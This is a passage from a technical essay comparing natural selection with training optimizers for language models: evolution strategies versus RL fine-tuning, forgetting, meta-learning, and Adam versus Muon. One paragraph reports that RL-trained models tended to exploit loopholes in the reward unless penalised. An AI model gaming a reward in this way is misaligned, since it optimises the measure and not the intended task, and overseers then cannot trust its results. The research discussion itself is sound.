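The figures match because population shares and a model's probabilities respond to a small boost in the same way. A growth advantage of 0.01 for one unit of time multiplies a type's relative size by about 1.01, and adding 0.01 to a logit does the same to an answer's relative probability. The same formula therefore describes how fitness changes shares and how each logit changes the expected reward.

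Selection changes the shares by these amounts, whereas RL changes the logits by these amounts and the model then converts the logits back into probabilities. That conversion makes each answer's probability affect the change a second time. B therefore becomes more than five times as common as C under RL, while selection increases both by the same percentage and keeps B five times as common.

Dividing each RL push by the answer's probability gives −0.3, +0.7 and +0.7, which would make RL match selection exactly. In Frank's terms, this changes the metric but not the force. An existing method, the natural gradient, makes the same correction by measuring each step by how much it changes the probabilities. The correction would lead to the solution that the theorem in *RL's Razor* describes, with B still five times as likely as C.

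### A proof about lineages, and what it leaves out

Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls Frank's law "taxonomic rather than generative". It sorts an algorithm into parts but doesn't identify an evolutionary process that would produce it. Grimmer supplies one for organisms that reproduce asexually. The proof divides a large population into lineages, each with a bell-shaped spread of genotypes around an average *φ*, with variance *σ*². If the variance is small and fitness is *F*, the average in the next generation is approximately:

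*φ*′ = *φ* + *σ*² ∇ log *F*(*φ*) + *ξ*

This is gradient ascent with the lineage's variance as the learning rate. Mutation widens the lineage in every generation, so the modeller follows only a randomly chosen part of it, which produces the noise *ξ*. The noise must have variance *μ*² − (*σ*′² − *σ*²), where *μ*² is the variance that mutation adds. If *μ*² is 0.01 and the lineage's variance falls from 0.50 (*σ*²) to 0.47 (*σ*′²), the noise variance is 0.04. Summing the lineages, weighted by their fitness, recovers the evolution of the whole population.

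Many optimizers simulate evolution once they include this noise, though Adam also needs a change to its momentum. Developers who lower the learning rate during training don't normally add the extra noise that the formula requires, so ordinary training has the form of Grimmer's equation but doesn't faithfully simulate a lineage.

Both derivations leave out much of the biology. Grimmer's proof excludes sexual recombination and assumes that an organism's fitness doesn't depend on which others are around, which rules out most competition and cooperation. The noise in the parent-and-offspring model also doesn't match the noise in stochastic gradient descent. If two weights always respond to the same training examples, sampling errors in stochastic gradient descent move them together, whereas random mutations move them independently. The model's main result is also less surprising than it looks,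 because when mutations are very small and equally likely in every direction, only the slope distinguishes one direction from another, so almost any preference for fitter variants will produce a step along it.

The most important omission for the comparison with AI is the indirect route from genome to brain. Pope's contrast between evolution and learning would hold even if both used the same update rule, because it concerns what the rule changes, which is a genome in evolution and a finished network in learning. This counts against the fourth premise, since genes would still be a separate channel from learning.

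### Evolution strategies in place of reinforcement learning

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, were the first to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters by evolution strategies (ES). In each step, they made 30 copies of the model and added small random noise to every weight of each copy. The copies attempted the same problems, always choosing the most probable next token, so differences in their scores came from their weights and not from luck in sampling. The update then moved the original model towards the better copies and away from the worse ones:

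*θ*′ = *θ* + *α* × average of (*Z* × *ε*)

Here *ε* is a copy's noise, *Z* is its score relative to the others, and *α* sets the size of the step. Earlier work on networks with at most a few million parameters used populations of 10,000 or more, and many researchers assumed that ES could not train networks with billions.

Qiu and colleagues compared ES with two RL algorithms, PPO and GRPO, on the Countdown puzzle. These are the percentages of puzzles that the models solved:

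| Model | Before training | Best RL result | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Later comparisons were much closer. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown and got 53.0% with ES and 56.4% with GRPO. GRPO was ahead in seven of eight comparisons, usually by no more than three or four points. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) used a newer 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and ES beat GRPO on all four tasks when ES ran for 300 steps. GRPO's Countdown score for one model ranged from 14.8% to 56.4%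 between research groups, so the first study's large gaps were probably due largely to how it set up RL.

The change of optimizer is also less radical than the word "evolution" suggests. ES never calculates a gradient by tracing errors back through the network, but its average update still follows the gradient of an objective slightly different from RL's. RL maximizes the expected reward of one model, whereas *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) defines the ES objective as the expected reward over a population of randomly altered models. RL also compares different answers from the same model, while ES compares answers from slightly different models.

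This difference may affect what a model learns to do when the reward has a loophole. Qiu and colleagues report that models trained with RL tended to exploit the reward unless a penalty was added, while models trained with ES kept behaving reasonably. They suggest that a loophole is harder to exploit when it must work for a whole distribution of models. If this holds on other tasks, the choice of optimizer would affect a model's behaviour as well as its accuracy.

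### Evolution strategies and forgetting

ES changes the weights far more than RL does. Hoy and colleagues trained their model on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension in turn, with 100 steps of ES per task, and compared it with a model that learned the same tasks through GRPO. After all four tasks, the two models differed from the starting model as follows:

| Measure | ES | GRPO |
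|---|---|---|
| Total size of the weight change | 173.0 | 1.84 |
| Weights unchanged | 2.1% | 87.7% |
| General knowledge, in percentage points | −3.7 | +0.8 |
| Instruction following, in percentage points | +2.2 | −1.3 |

Most of the movement is accidental. If a weight has nothing to do with the task, but the noise happened to raise it in the best copy and lower it in the worst, the update will raise it. With 30 copies and billions of weights, this happens at every step, so the irrelevant weights change at random. Hoy and colleagues calculate that the squared distance from the starting model should grow as *α*²*dT*/*N*, where *d* is the number of weights, *T* the number of steps and *N* the number of copies. For their settings (*α* = 0.00075, *N* = 30 and about 4 billion weights), the formula predicts a distance of about 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. The measured distances were 87.3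 and 173.0.

According to *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026), ES moves the model 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for each unit it moves in a direction that improves the model. The model still works because many weight changes in a large network barely affect its outputs. When Hoy and colleagues averaged the ES and GRPO weights in various proportions, the mixtures did about as well as the two originals, so the random movement had not taken ES to a solution incompatible with GRPO's.

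This drift can still damage abilities the model already had. Abdi and colleagues tracked a model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, while it learned Countdown. ES had nearly reached its best Countdown score after about 200 steps, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10% below its peak. Under GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable. The random-walk formula would predict the continued decline under ES, because the weights keep drifting after the model stops learning. The formula also suggests a remedy, since using four times as many copies would halve the distance the weights drift.

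These results fit poorly with the proposed law that forgetting depends on how far a model's answers to the new questions have moved. In the chemistry stage, Hoy and colleagues measured nearly the same KL divergence on chemistry questions for ES (1.42) and GRPO (1.31), but general knowledge fell by 1.6 points under ES and rose by 0.5 under GRPO. ES also changed answers on tasks it was not training. In the mathematics stage, for example, the divergence on chemistry questions was 0.62 for ES and 0.01 for GRPO. The amounts varied a lot between runs, but they support Luo and colleagues' argument that researchers should measure drift on old tasks. Drift on the new task may predict forgetting only when the optimizer mainly changes answers on that task.

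Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, dispute the link between drift and forgetting. They found that a small set of the larger weight changes accounted for the gains from ES and that most of the rest did little. With suitable settings, the models largely kept their other abilities. They attribute the earlier damage to overfitting, because Abdi and colleagues had trained on only 200 examples per task. Hoy and colleagues also used 200 examples per task. But in both studies, models trained with GRPO on the same number of examples had no comparable loss of general knowledge or common sense, so overfitting can explain the damage only if ES is more prone to it.

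The present evidence suggests that the optimizer can affect how much a model forgets, which gives the objection some support, but the effect looks modest compared with that of the training text. Chen and colleagues used gradient descent throughout, and their 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost over 20 points more on old tasks when it learned from a larger model's answers than when it learned from answers it wrote during training. The comparison is rough because the models and tests differed, but it is the opposite of what someone who sorts channels by optimizer would expect.

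### A wider range of solutions

Models trained with ES and RL also differ in how many problems they can solve with repeated attempts. Ba and colleagues trained three models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using ES and the RL method GRPO with matched compute. GRPO improved the average success rate on a single attempt more than ES did. But with 16 or 32 attempts, the GRPO models did worse than their starting models in 15 of 18 comparisons, while ES raised the average in both cases. The averages for a fourth model, trained on harder problems, showed the same pattern.

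Their explanation is that GRPO reinforces the successful answers one model is already likely to give, so its answers become less varied. A population of different models has an advantage. Suppose one model solves a problem 10% of the time and another solves it 50% of the time. If each makes one attempt, at least one succeeds 55% of the time, compared with 51% for two attempts by a single model with the average success rate of 30%. However, ES finishes with one model, and Ba and colleagues prove that the advantage carries over to it only under certain conditions.

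This result changes how to read the earlier evidence that RL sharpens abilities without adding any. Some of the narrowing that researchers have attributed to learning from rewards may come from GRPO in particular, since ES used the same kind of reward and largely avoided the narrowing. Ba and colleagues also ran ES and GRPO one after the other, in both orders, to combine GRPO's better first attempts with the wider coverage of ES. Those runs used two very different update rules within a single stage, with the same reward.

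### Evolving the starting point and learning the rest

Evolution strategies still change the pretrained weights, so they don't reproduce the separation between what an animal inherits and what it learns. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* reproduces this separation in small networks, using a method called evolutionary conditioning. Each network inherits starting weights and then trains on a task by gradient descent. The networks that perform best after training produce offspring, which inherit their parents' starting weights with small random changes, but none of what their parents learned.

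One task was to balance a pole on a moving platform for up to 1,000 time steps. Ordinary evolution and ordinary gradient descent both produced networks that balanced it for all 1,000. After 2,000 generations of evolutionary conditioning, the networks lasted about five steps, no better than untrained networks, which lasted seven. But in the same situation, they pushed in the same direction as the successful networks more often than chance would predict.

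In the other task, the networks learned facts about living things, such as that a canary can fly. A network with no evolutionary history needed an average of 1,597 passes through the data, while one that started from weights conditioned over 4,000 generations needed 148. The order of learning also changed. Ordinary networks learn to distinguish plants from animals before birds from fish, but the conditioned networks separated all the categories at about the same time.

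Evolving the faster learning took about 40 million passes (4,000 generations of 100 networks, with 100 passes per network), all on the same task that the final network then had to learn. One reviewer, whose comments *eLife* published with the study, would have preferred evolution on a range of tasks and thought it implausible for a parent to hand down an entire set of weights. The reviewer also asked for a control in which networks repeatedly train briefly and then receive random noise, without any selection. Until someone runs this control, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from selection.

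The other reviewer pointed out that the two-level structure doesn't require evolution. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a method from 2017, uses gradient descent at both levels. An inner loop trains the network on a task for a few steps, and an outer loop adjusts the starting weights so that the inner loop works better next time. Suppose a weight has to reach 2 for one task and 10 for another. A starting value of 6 suits neither task, but it is only 4 away from both targets. The reviewer considered evolutionary conditioning a rediscovery of ES-MAML, a later variant that uses evolution in the outer loop and gradient descent in the inner one.

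MAML is a counterexample to the fourth premise. It uses one kind of update rule, yet the starting weights persist from task to task while the changes from the inner loop do not, much as genes outlive what an individual learns. Pretraining a model with gradient descent and then fine-tuning it with ES uses two very different rules, but the changes from both end up mixed together in the same weights. A developer who wanted separate channels would have to change what each generation of models passes on, but could keep the same optimizer.

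### Different optimizers for pretraining and fine-tuning

The objection's third premise also needs qualifying, because real training doesn't always use one optimizer throughout. Developers pretrained several large open models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, with Muon. Muon and Adam both start from the gradient, but Adam scales the step for each weight separately, while Muon adjusts the step for a whole matrix of weights together so that it is about equally strong in every direction the matrix can act on.

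Adam and Muon can fit the same data with different weights. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) shows, in a simplified analysis, that a stand-in for Adam finds the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible, while Muon finds the one with the smallest overall effect on inputs of a given size. If a network with inputs 3 and 1 must output 10, Adam's stand-in would give both inputs a weight of 2.5, and Muon would give them weights of 3 and 1. Both solutions output 10, but further training would start from different weights.

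To see whether this matters, Qu and colleagues pretrained two 561-million-parameter models on about 11 billion tokens, one with each optimizer, then fine-tuned both models with both optimizers. The table gives the models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, as a fraction of its value before fine-tuning:

| Pretrained with | Fine-tuned with Adam | Fine-tuned with Muon |
|---|---|---|
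| Adam | 0.710 | 0.719 |
| Muon | 0.739 | 0.716 |

Both models did better when the optimizer stayed the same. Switching made the Adam model about 1% worse and the Muon model about 3% worse. The gap was larger for Llama 2 7B, which had been pretrained with Adam. Fine-tuning with Adam raised its score on school mathematics to 61.7%, compared with 57.4% for Muon. Qu and colleagues think that a mismatched optimizer disrupts more of what the model learned in pretraining. In support of this, the gap almost disappeared when they used LoRA, which limits how much fine-tuning can change the model.

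*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) finds a less symmetrical pattern in models with only 60 million parameters. Models pretrained with AdamW learned mathematics with less forgetting when they were also fine-tuned with AdamW, but the choice of fine-tuning optimizer hardly mattered for models pretrained with Muon. The Muon-pretrained models had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting after a short pretraining run. After a longer run, the AdamW-pretrained models did, regardless of which optimizer was used to fine-tune the Muon-pretrained ones. The choice of pretraining optimizer can therefore affect how much a model forgets during fine-tuning.

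These effects are real but small, which makes the fourth premise hard to defend. If Adam and Muon count as different update rules, then pretraining and fine-tuning are separate channels in a model that switches optimizers between stages and a single channel in a model that doesn't, even though the two models may differ by only a few percent. If Adam and Muon count as the same rule because both follow a gradient, then ES is hard to exclude because it also follows a gradient on average, and natural selection does too under the right assumptions.
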